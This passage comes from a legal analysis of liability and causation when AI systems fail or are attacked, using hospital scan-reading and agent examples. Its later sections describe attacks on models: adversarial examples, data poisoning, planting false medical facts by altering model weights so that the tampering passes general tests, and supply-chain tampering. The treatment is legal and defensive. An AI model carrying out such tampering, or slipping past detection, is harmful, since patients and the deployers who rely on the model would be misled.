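How staff responded to past alerts is a better guide to what they would have done. Suppose the logs show that they opened 90 of the last 100 scans with alerts within an hour. They would probably have opened this patient's scan promptly too if there had been an alert. If they had opened only 40, the developer could argue that an alert would have made no difference.

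In another version of the case, the software labels the scan "no bleed" and a radiologist agrees. An expert could test whether the label misled her by mixing the scan with ordinary ones and giving them to 20 other radiologists, only half of whom see the label. If eight of the ten without the label spot the bleed and only three of the ten with it do, the label probably caused her to miss it.

*Bolitho*, the case that limited the professional-practice defence, also dealt with this problem. A doctor carelessly failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, but said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that his family could win by proving either that she would have inserted the tube or that failing to insert it would have been negligent, but they proved neither. The rule stops a hospital from escaping liability by saying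 that its staff would carelessly have ignored an alert. It is less clear that the rule helps against the developer, because the carelessness would have been the hospital staff's.

### Preserving the evidence and rerunning the case

The patient's lawyer should write to the hospital and the developer immediately, asking them to preserve the evidence. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers points out that an injured person may own a product and still have no access to its software, which is a particular problem before a claim starts. English courts can order a likely defendant to disclose documents at that stage. An expert would then work through four steps:

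1. Secure the exact model version, the original scan file, the alert threshold and other settings, the logs, and the record of what staff saw and did. A screenshot is not enough, because the software may have used data that it did not display.
2. Run the same file through the same version with the same settings. If the score is again 0.31, the expert has reproduced the failure. If it isn't, some input or setting is probably missing.
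3. Change one factor at a time, such as the scanner's image-sharpening setting, and record the score after each change.
4. Run the file through the earlier version of the model, to see whether an update caused the miss.

The taskforce expects experiments of this kind to fill gaps in the evidence. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, and Mills & Reeve describes experts reviewing prompts and generating different scenarios. The expert only has to show which change would have led to a different result.

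Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that work together, so the expert should also test combinations. In this invented variation, the hospital changed its scanner settings and the developer released an update in the same month. An alert requires a score of at least 0.50.

| | Old scanner settings | New scanner settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| New model version | 0.58 | 0.31 |

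The system misses the bleed only when the new version is used with the new settings. Undoing either change would have triggered the alert, so both are but-for causes, and neither the hospital nor the developer can disprove causation by blaming the other. The expert should also check that adjusting the image file accurately imitates the old settings, for example by scanning a test object under both the old and new settings.

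### Varying outputs and updated models

Unlike the scan reader, a software agent built on a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, because the model usually generates text partly at random. A single rerun therefore proves little, so the expert has to repeat the test many times.

Suppose a bank's payment agent sent a client's money to the wrong account, and the client says the bank should have added a check on the payee. An expert runs the same invoice through the agent 200 times without the check, and it chooses the wrong account 40 times. In another 200 runs with the check, it does so 4 times. The check would have prevented 36 of the 40 errors, so the chance that its absence caused this one is about 90%. If the check had reduced the errors only to 24, the chance would be 40%, and the client would probably lose. These figures are invented, and a real test would be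 informative only if the expert recreated the agent's full input, including earlier messages and retrieved documents.

If the developer has replaced the model since the accident, the claimant should ask for an archived copy. An application developer that rents its model from another company may not have one. If no copy is available, the expert can use the closest surviving version, but must first show that it behaves like the original by running it on old cases for which the hospital recorded the original's scores. A version that reproduces 97 of 100 recorded scores is a reasonable substitute, but 60 is too few.

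A newer version of the system that catches a bleed the old one missed does not prove that the old one was defective when the developer supplied it. American federal courts generally do not admit evidence of later fixes to prove negligence or a defect, though a claimant may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes that.

### Statistical proof

Sometimes nobody can rerun the case, for example when a surgical guidance system has kept no record of what it displayed. The claimant may then have to rely on complication rates. In this invented example, complications rise from 2 to 5 per 1,000 operations after a hospital starts using a faulty system. The relative risk, meaning the new rate divided by the old one, is 2.5. As with the missed bleeds on the new scanner, the probability that the system caused a particular patient's complication is the number of extra cases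 divided by the total, here three in five. In terms of relative risk, that is:

(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 60%

If complications rise only from 2 to 3, the relative risk is 1.5 and the probability that the failure caused a given complication is 33%. At a relative risk of exactly 2 the probability is 50%, which falls just short because the claimant must show more than 50%. This is why lawyers speak of "doubling the risk".

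The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The system caused the rise.** The hospital may have started treating sicker patients or recording complications more carefully. Raw injury reports, such as those about the TruDi surgical navigation system, cannot support the calculation unless someone also knows how many operations took place.
- **The rise is not chance.** With 1,000 operations before and 1,000 after, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.5 to 13, so the figures prove almost nothing. With 100,000 of each, it runs from about 2.1 to 2.9.
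- **The claimant is typical.** If complications among patients over 75 rose only from 6 to 9 per 1,000, the figure for an 80-year-old is 33%, whatever the overall average.
- **The system protected nobody.** If it prevented one of the two original complications and caused four new ones, the total would still be five, but the system would have caused 80% of them.
- **The system did not merely bring complications forward.** If a faulty dosing tool causes strokes in March that would otherwise have happened in June, a study that counts strokes for the whole year will find no increase.

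*ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on the legal blog Tortini, disputes the last point. It criticises an American reference manual for judges for treating earlier onset as a reason to distrust the doubling calculation, and argues that researchers can measure the relative risk within specific periods after exposure. That would work for the strokes if the hospital recorded when each one happened.

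Courts may still refuse statistical proof. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology mainly addresses whether something can cause a disease, not whether it did so in one person. Statistical proof can also be criticised as unfair. If the probability that the system caused each patient's harm is 60%, all five patients could recover full damages, although the system harmed only three of them. If it is 33%, none of the three patients recovers damages, including the one the system harmed.

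American courts often use the threshold anyway. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists decisions that treat a relative risk above 2 as the minimum, including *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), where a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion on causation. English judges are more divided. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), Lord Rodger thought statistics alone could not prove what had happened to an individual. A patient should therefore add evidence about the particular operation, such as a surgeon's recollection that the display showed an instrument in the wrong place.

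### Inferences when evidence is missing

A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse. Bags do not normally fall on people if those in charge of them take care, so the warehouse owners had to offer an explanation.

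In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) thinks this will rarely work for AI diagnosis, because even validated systems miss cases and several organisations may share control of them.

A claimant may find it easier to prove causation if the defendant failed to keep records that it should have kept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's employee claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise, though it should have. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view his evidence generously and the employer's critically. According to Deka Chambers, the taskforce thinks that a court might do the same if an application developer failed to record a system's inputs, or a professional failed to write down why an output seemed reliable, when they should have done so.

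A court can draw an inference against a defendant from a missing record only if the defendant had a duty to keep it. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had been obliged to keep it. Berz adds that the purpose of the duty must be to protect against the kind of uncertainty that has arisen. Even then, the burden of proof stays with the claimant. American federal courts can order measures to cure the prejudice when a party loses electronic evidence that it should have taken reasonable steps to preserve. But they let a jury presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

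### Several causes at once

The but-for test works badly when several causes combine. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which involved a breach by his employer. He won because the dust from the breach had materially contributed to his disease, meaning its contribution was more than trivial.

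*Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) is closer to the case of the missed brain bleed. A hospital carelessly delayed a CT scan for a man with appendicitis while an infection spread through his body. The Privy Council held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage to his heart and lungs. The patient with the brain bleed could rely on this decision if doctors agree that pressure from the blood damaged his brain hour by hour but can't say how much damage each hour did.

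In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), the Court of Appeal extended the doctrine of material contribution to injuries that cannot be divided between their causes, and a defendant that contributes to such an injury is liable for all of it. But as Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains, a claimant must first prove that the suspected cause can produce the disease. Mr Holmes had worked with a toxic solvent and developed Parkinson's disease, and he lost because he could not prove that the solvent can cause it. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025) criticises the decision for blurring the distinction between contributing to harm and increasing its risk. The Court of Appeal has since stressed the doctrine's narrow limits in a case about psychiatric care, according to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025).

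The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason why the doctrine of material contribution could not apply to AI. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, report the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together exceed a pollution threshold. If either plant's waste alone would have stayed below the threshold, each plant already satisfies the but-for test. The doctrine matters more when three plants each discharge 40 units and the threshold is 75. Any two of them would exceed it, so each operator can argue that its own plant's waste made no difference.

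The House of Lords made a more radical exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos. The workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, but scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. The court held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. Otherwise each employer could have escaped liability by blaming the others.

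In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd*, decided together with *Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore*, the UK Supreme Court applied this exception to a single employer. An office worker's exposure to asbestos at a factory had increased her risk of mesothelioma by only 18%, so the probability that it caused her disease was about 15%. The court still held the employer liable, ruling that claimants in such cases do not have to show that the exposure doubled their risk.

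The limits of *Fairchild* make it a poor fit for most AI claims. It applies only if the competing causes work in the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), excess oxygen was one of five possible causes of a premature baby's blindness, and showing that it had increased the risk was not enough to prove causation. Outside mesothelioma cases, a defendant may also have to pay only for its share of the risk. In *Rehman* (2026), a judge struck out 23 claims over deaths from Covid-19 in care homes. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that the claims failed because the families lacked evidence, which is different from causation being scientifically impossible to prove.

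The taskforce suggests the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to relax the test for causation, as in *Fairchild*. *Rehman* makes this less likely, since most gaps in the evidence in AI cases exist because someone kept no logs or deleted a model, not because science cannot supply an answer. Berz thinks any broad change would probably need legislation. *Fairchild* might apply if faulty planning software led two hospitals each to give a patient too much radiation, the patient developed a cancer that only radiation could explain, and nobody could tell which dose caused it. It might apply there because the uncertainty would come from cancer biology rather than from the software.

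American courts have a similar but narrower rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his.

### Losing a chance

A late diagnosis may reduce a patient's chance of recovery when that chance was already below 50%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor failed to refer a man with a lump under his arm, which cut the man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived ten years even if the doctor had referred him, and it refused to treat the lost chance as an injury in itself.

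Many American states allow claims for a lost chance of survival or recovery, though others, including Texas, do not. Courts that allow them usually multiply the full damages by the reduction in the patient's chance. In a hypothetical case where faulty software cut a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 15% and full damages were $1 million, the award would be 25% of that, or $250,000.

English law allows damages more readily for lost financial opportunities. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman recovered damages for losing the chance to win a beauty contest. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claimant can recover for a lost chance that depended on what a third party would have done. A company that missed a negotiation because of a faulty AI adviser could therefore recover part of the lost profit if it showed that it would probably have negotiated and that it had a real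 chance of a better deal.

### Records worth keeping

Good records can help either side, and they also help a hospital and a developer settle which of them should pay.

| Record | How it can help a claimant | How it can help a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Original input, model version and settings | An expert can reproduce the failure. | An expert can show that a sound version would also have missed the bleed. |
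| Output, time, and who saw it | The hospital received an alert but left the patient waiting. | The developer's tool raised the alert promptly. |
| What the user decided and why | The doctor accepted the output without checking it. | The doctor had a good clinical reason for the decision. |
| Updates, equipment changes and test results | Nobody retested the tool after a change. | Accuracy stayed the same after the change. |
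| An agent's instructions, retrieved documents, actions and approvals | The agent moved money without the approval it needed. | The client had approved the payment. |

When keeping records, people are most likely to leave out the reason for a decision, even though a sentence written at the time is more convincing than an explanation given two years later. Berz recommends recording both the output and how the clinician came to accept, modify or reject it.

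When the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for litigation, since an adult in England usually has three years to bring an injury claim and a child has until age 21. A hospital should keep the logs for at least as long as patients can sue. It should also restrict who can read them, because the logs contain medical information.

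## When an attacker caused the failure

Sometimes the expert's tests show that the software missed the bleed because somebody tampered with the scan or the model. The obvious person to sue is the attacker, who meant to do harm.

### Claims against the attacker

An attacker who deliberately injures someone or steals money is liable under ordinary tort law, for example for battery or deceit. American victims may also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It is mostly a criminal statute, but section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation sue the violator. According to Di Giacomo's *Civil Lawsuits Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, most businesses must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. They must also sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

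Tampering with a patient's diagnosis or treatment can support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act even without a $5,000 loss. But the Act defines damage and loss mainly in terms of data, computer systems and the cost of restoring them, so an injured patient should add an ordinary tort claim. Section 1030(g) bars the patient from suing the developer under the Act for negligently designed software.

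American courts used to disagree about when a person obtains information by "exceeding" their permitted access to a computer, which the Act prohibits. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that applied this ban to anyone who used permitted access for an improper purpose, such as breaking a website's terms of service. Three others required the person to get past a technical barrier. The Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because a person exceeds permitted access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. *Van Buren* did not narrow the separate ban on intentionally damaging a computer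 by sending it code or commands, which applies to both insiders and outsiders.

The Act therefore suits break-ins better than attacks that trick a model. In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that someone who submits an altered image through the normal channel probably violates neither provision, because the attacker bypasses no barrier and corrupts no data. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar and colleagues had suggested that the Act might cover such attacks, because a cheque image altered to make a bank's software read a higher amount could count as code, and the bank's lost money as damage. The later view fits the Act's definition of damage better. Someone who hacks into a hospital's archive and alters a stored scan violates the Act on either view.

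In England, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates crimes but no right to sue, so victims rely on ordinary torts. English courts will make orders against attackers who haven't been identified, as "persons unknown". In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a ransom of $950,000 in bitcoin. Investigators traced most of the coins to an exchange, and the High Court stopped anyone from moving them. This remedy is little use to an injured patient, because the patient has paid no ransom to trace.

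*Cybersecurity of Hospitals* (2020) reports that attackers are often nearly impossible to identify, because few hospital departments can collect the necessary digital traces and attackers take payment in anonymous cryptocurrencies. Attackers may also live in a country that will not enforce a foreign judgment, and liability insurance rarely covers deliberate harm. Insiders are easier to find, and Goodwin (2018) lists former employees and competitors among the usual targets of civil suits under the Act. But few employees could pay for a patient's lifelong care. Claimants therefore tend to sue an organisation that might have prevented the crime, as an American soldier did in *Hencely v. Fluor* after a contractor's worker wounded him in a suicide bombing.

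### American law on crimes by third parties

A company in this position will argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the Restatements of Torts, this argument succeeds only in some cases. Under section 448 of the Second Restatement, a deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that someone was likely to take that opportunity. Under section 449, a crime also does not relieve the defendant of liability if its likelihood was one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless.

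Under section 34 of the Third Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. If a hospital leaves its image archive without a password, the risk is that somebody will alter the images, so the hospital is still liable when a hacker does. If the hospital's only mistake was failing to retest the scan reader after buying a new scanner, it would probably not be liable for a hacker's interference, because that is a different risk.

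The claimant must also show that the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime. Americans generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but some relationships create one. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an attacker assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of her building. The landlord had withdrawn the doorman and other security although it knew that crime in the building was rising. A federal appeals court in Washington held the landlord liable because only it could protect the hallways. A patient similarly cannot inspect a hospital's network or install a safeguard. *Judge allows portions of Ascension data breach lawsuit to proceed* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that a federal judge in Missouri relied on the relationship between patients and their healthcare provider in allowing negligence claims over a 2024 ransomware attack to proceed.

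A defendant can also owe a duty because its own conduct created the risk. *In re Change Healthcare* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerned an attack on the largest US clearinghouse for medical claims. According to the complaint, criminals entered with a junior employee's stolen password and went unnoticed for nine days. The company then took its platform offline, and healthcare providers could not submit claims or receive payment. The judge held that companies have no general duty to safeguard data but must take reasonable care if their own conduct, which could include weak security, creates a foreseeable risk. The attack did not break the causal chain at this stage, because proper security would allegedly have kept the criminals out and made the shutdown unnecessary.

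The court assumed the allegations were true, and the case involved no machine learning. The ruling is also a weak precedent for recovering lost money in other states, because the defendants did not argue that Minnesota's economic loss rule barred the negligence claims.

### The English starting point

English judges are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case that English courts follow, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, since it did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there and had no reason to expect a fire. Lord Goff said there is no general duty to prevent third parties from causing harm, but he recognised exceptions.

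One exception applies when the defendant has taken on responsibility for protecting the claimant. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in, and the decorator had to pay for what was stolen. A developer that promises to secure a hospital's scan reader and leaves a default password in place behaves in much the same way.

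Another exception covers defendants with control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their supervisors slept, and the offenders damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable. Control over an employee does not always make the employer liable. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against his employer published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his job. A hospital could make the same argument about an employee who sabotages its software. If it succeeded, the patient would have to prove that the hospital itself was careless.

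The "source of danger" exception, which the UK taskforce discussed for AI models, will probably help few claimants. A&O Shearman adds that even if a model developer owed a duty under this exception, its safeguards might show that it had met the standard of care.

English judges have also resisted negligence claims over stolen data. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim after hackers attacked a chain of electronics shops, because data protection law already covered the retailer's duties and the customer had suffered only distress. Neither reason applies to a patient who suffers a brain injury because of an attack, since his hospital plainly owes him a duty of care. His main difficulty would be proving that reasonable care included protection against that attack. He would have an easier claim against a manufacturer under the EU's strict liability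 rules, because a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

### Proving that the attack was foreseeable

To show that an attack was foreseeable, the claimant needs evidence that predates it and concerns the same kind of attack. Proof that criminals target hospitals does not show that anyone should have expected them to alter scans. But the claimant does not have to show that the defendant could have predicted the exact pattern of altered pixels.

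Published research is the easiest evidence to find that an attack was foreseeable. By 2020, researchers had posted more than 2,000 papers on attacking machine learning, including work on altered X-rays, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues. A defendant can reply that criminals are unlikely to do what researchers did in a laboratory. Official warnings are harder to dismiss. The same paper mentions a notice from CERT, a US federally funded security centre, that most machine learning classifiers are open to manipulation. It also reports that two researchers copied the model behind Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, and used the copy to write messages that got past the real one. This was the first weakness in a machine learning system to be listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. An entry about the defendant's own product is far better evidence than a general notice, because the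 defendant can learn from it what to fix.

Earlier incidents show that real attackers are interested. The complaint in *Change Healthcare* alleged that the parent company faced more than 450,000 intrusion attempts a year, but the judge relied on the defendants' more specific acknowledgement that a cyberattack might disrupt or shut down their operations.

A defendant's own test results can be the most damaging evidence. If a developer's security team fooled the scan reader in testing and the company then released it unchanged, the company cannot call the attack unforeseeable. Not testing doesn't protect the developer either, because courts also consider what it should have known.

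The type of harm must be foreseeable too. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital while a nearby hospital was under cyberattack. At neighbouring hospitals, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Given research like this, a hospital would struggle to argue that it expected a cyberattack to affect only its records.

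### The argument that no defence is complete

Developers will say that they cannot make a model immune to attack, and the science supports them. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2018) cite research arguing that adversarial examples will exist for any image recogniser that makes some errors on test data. They add that courts had no industry standard for distinguishing careless from responsible development, and NIST's later taxonomy of attacks does not provide one.

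A developer has a good defence if the claimant says only that it should have built a model nobody could fool, because how to do that is still an unsolved research problem. But this is a poor answer to a claimant who identifies an ordinary precaution that would have kept the attacker away from the model or limited the damage. For example, without solving that problem, a hospital could restrict who can change stored scans, compare each file with the scanner's original, and have a radiologist read every scan within an hour.

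*Change Healthcare* shows how to plead such a case. The providers listed six failings, including the lack of a second login check, poor monitoring, and a backup that the attackers could reach from the main system. The judge accepted that a breach alone does not prove carelessness, but contrasted this complaint with one that another court had dismissed because it did not explain what was wrong with the security.

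A precaution that works only some of the time can also support a claim, if it would have stopped more than half of the attacks that succeed without it. An expert can test this by repeating the attack with and without the precaution, as with the bank's payment agent. The trials must let the attacker adapt to the precaution, because a real attacker facing it might have tried something else.

### The Springhill case

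*Kidd v. Springhill* involved a cyberattack, a failure of clinical monitoring and a death. According to Kidd's *First Amended Complaint* (2020), ransomware disabled the computers at Springhill Memorial Hospital in Mobile, Alabama, on 9 July 2019. The hospital told reporters that patient care was unaffected. A week later it admitted Teiranni Kidd to have her labour induced, without telling her about the attack.

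Staff could normally follow a baby's heart rate on a screen at the nurses' station, but according to the complaint, the attack left only a paper record at the bedside. The baby's heart rate began to drop repeatedly at about 9:30 am on 17 July. Nobody performed a caesarean, and Nicko Silar was born shortly before 11:30 with the umbilical cord around her neck and severe brain damage. She died nine months later.

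Kidd sued the hospital, the obstetrician Katelyn Parnell and Parnell's practice. FDD (2021) reports that the Russian gang Ryuk was probably behind the attack, but the gang was not a defendant. Kidd accused the hospital of hiding the attack and said she would have gone elsewhere if she had known. She also alleged that it had no adequate plan for working without its computers and had not trained its nurses to do so. Her allegations about the attack concern how the hospital prepared and responded, so she would not need to prove how the criminals got in.

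Text messages gave Kidd unusually good evidence of causation. *A Death Due to Ransomware* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Parnell texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the monitor readout, and wrote in another message, "This was preventable." The hospital replied that it had stayed open because doctors thought it was safe to do so, and that any duty to tell Kidd about the attack was Parnell's. It asked the judge to dismiss the concealment claim, according to the Associated Press (2021).

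Causation was still open to dispute. The complaint also alleges that the hospital was at fault for gaps in the heart tracing after 10:31, when a nurse noted that the monitor's straps had come off, a problem the ransomware did not cause. The hospital could have argued that bedside staff had the information they needed and failed to act on it, though it might have been liable for that failure anyway.

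No jury resolved this question because the parties settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before trial, as McGee (2024) reports in *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*. A month later, Kidd's lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement, saying that the hospital was refusing to pay unless she accepted new terms. The amount is secret. Because it settled, the case sets no precedent on superseding cause, but it is useful as a model for a complaint.

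Lawyers McGee interviewed disagreed about how many such cases will follow. Steven Teppler expected claims about security failures to be easier to bring than ordinary malpractice claims. Rachel Rose thought the difficulty of proving causation might explain why nobody had sued over a similar death before. Her caution seems justified, since few claimants will have a doctor's text message calling the death preventable.

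The complaint does not suggest that the attackers manipulated a machine learning system. Screens went dark, and staff knew at once that they had to work on paper. A machine learning system that reads scans may keep producing plausible scores while under attack, so staff would not know to stop relying on it. Kidd's argument about concealment would help a patient only if the hospital had learned of the tampering before it treated him. Her argument about preparation would apply more easily, because a hospital that depends on such a system also needs a way to read scans without it.

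### Questions for any attacked system

In this invented version of the missed bleed, a technician whom the hospital has dismissed logs into its image archive with a password that nobody cancelled. He adds faint noise to the patient's scan, and the score falls from 0.62 to 0.31. The patient's lawyer could work through these questions:

1. **Was this kind of attack foreseeable?** Research on altered scans helps, but a record of another former employee logging in would help more.
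2. **Did the defendant have a duty to guard against it?** The hospital did, because the patient was in its care and it controlled the archive. The developer probably did not, unless it had promised to secure the archive or check the files.
3. **Which reasonable safeguard was missing?** Cancelling the password would have cost almost nothing, so the hospital cannot rely on the difficulty of making the model immune.
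4. **Would that safeguard have stopped this attack and prevented the injury?** If the technician also knew a colleague's password, cancelling his own might have changed nothing. The patient would then need a different safeguard, such as an automatic comparison with the scanner's original file, and evidence that it would have led to an operation in time.

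## Which attacks best support a claim

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar and colleagues examined how American law applies to each of the main attacks. Their firmer conclusions concern the attacker. Someone who alters a model while a customer downloads it over an insecure connection appears to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They thought the Act could plausibly cover poisoning too, as in an experiment where false records in a medical dataset changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. They were less sure about systems that learn from their users, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is hard to say when an ordinary message becomes an attack. They concluded that copyright law would probably not help the owner of a copied model.

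They found much less support for a victim's claim against the vendor. Their example was a consumer camera drone that causes damage after an adversarial example fools its image recogniser. Without an industry standard, they could not say whether the manufacturer had been negligent. Courts had also generally not held software vendors liable under product liability for ordinary cyberattacks. If the drone company had taken its model from academic researchers and run it on another company's cloud, it was unclear how a court would divide the blame.

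The law has partly adapted since then. Under the new EU directive, a person injured by that drone can sue both its manufacturer and the maker of a defective component. In the United States, judges have let some negligence claims over conventional cyberattacks proceed. But the standard of care remains unsettled. A note in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues disclaims any legal standard, requirement or defence, so a developer can't treat the taxonomy as a safe harbour. A claimant can still use it to show which attacks a competent developer should have known about by March 2025.

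### Five tests for a claim

The following tests help compare possible claims against a developer or deployer, but courts do not apply them as a formal checklist.

1. **Recoverable harm.** The attack injured someone, damaged property, or caused another loss for which a contract or statute allows compensation.
2. **Foreseeability.** Researchers, officials or the defendant's own staff had described this kind of attack before it happened.
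3. **An available and customary safeguard.** Similar organisations already used a precaution that would probably have stopped the attack.
4. **Traceable causation.** An expert can connect the attack to this wrong output, and the output to this harm.
5. **A defendant who can pay.** The careless party has money or insurance, and no immunity or contract term protects it.

A claimant can win without proving that a precaution was customary, as the owners of the sunken barges did in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a jury will more readily blame a defendant who skipped a precaution everyone else took. Weak evidence that the harm was foreseeable may become stronger once the defendant hands over its internal tests. A claim with no recoverable harm will usually fail whatever else the claimant proves.

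### Known flaws that nobody patched

Claims tend to be strongest when the attack exploits the ordinary software around a model rather than the model itself. This software includes operating systems, servers and image libraries, and its makers publish and fix its flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who exploited a memory bug in OpenCV, a widely used image library, to make a system misclassify its input. If an intruder used a published flaw of that kind to change a patient's score, the patient could sue the hospital in negligence for not installing the fix. If the developer had built the unpatched library into its product and supplied no update, the patient could sue the developer too.

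The Equifax breach shows how useful a published fix is to claimants. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation released a fix for a serious flaw in Struts, a tool for building websites. Equifax, an American credit bureau, left one of its systems unpatched, and from May intruders used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. A federal judge in Georgia allowed negligence claims to proceed in 2019, and a settlement later provided up to $425 million for consumers. The fix helped claimants meet two tests, because it proved that the danger was known and that a remedy existed.

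The hospital's strongest defence is that it needed time to test the patch before installing it, since a bad update could stop a medical device from working. That could excuse a delay of two weeks, but hardly one of a year. The hospital may also argue that the attacker had a stolen password and would have got in even with the patch installed, so the patient needs logs that show how the attacker entered.

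When an intruder only took data, the difficulty is proving harm. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a federal judge in California refused to broaden an order limiting the class to nominal damages in a suit against a software vendor over a sprawling breach. Nominal damages are a token sum that recognises a wrong without measuring any loss.

### Tampering in the supply chain

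In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used that key to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' login credentials. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the tampered version was available for about two hours and that users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

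This claim would be very strong on foreseeability and safeguards. The company knew that the key had leaked and could have cancelled it at almost no cost, and other attackers had already tampered with LiteLLM in March. Proving harm and recovering money would be harder. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. In one pattern Martin describes, criminals run AI services on a stolen account and leave the victim with the bill, which is pure economic loss. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability, and the people who maintain such a tool may not be able to pay thousands of victims.

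Claimants may therefore do better against the company that installed the tool. After the March attack, Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). By late April it faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The OECD lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that the claims include negligence, breach of implied contract and breach of privacy. At least one early complaint names only Mercor, not LiteLLM's maker, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Suing Mercor is sensible because it collected the contractors' data and has far more money than LiteLLM's maker.

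An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The model still performed normally at other biomedical tasks, so a hospital that gave it a general test before using it might not detect the tampering.

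A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of its file, and a hospital can compare it with the file it received. This check is cheap and familiar, and it catches tampering on the way to the hospital, but not tampering before the developer computed the fingerprint. If somebody altered the file before the developer supplied it, the patient can bring a manufacturing defect claim. Causation is relatively easy to prove, because an expert can run the same scan or question through the clean and altered copies.

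The hospital's best defence is that it bought from a reputable supplier and every usual check found no problems. The claimant therefore has a better case against the supplier, if the supplier can pay damages.

### Prompt injection

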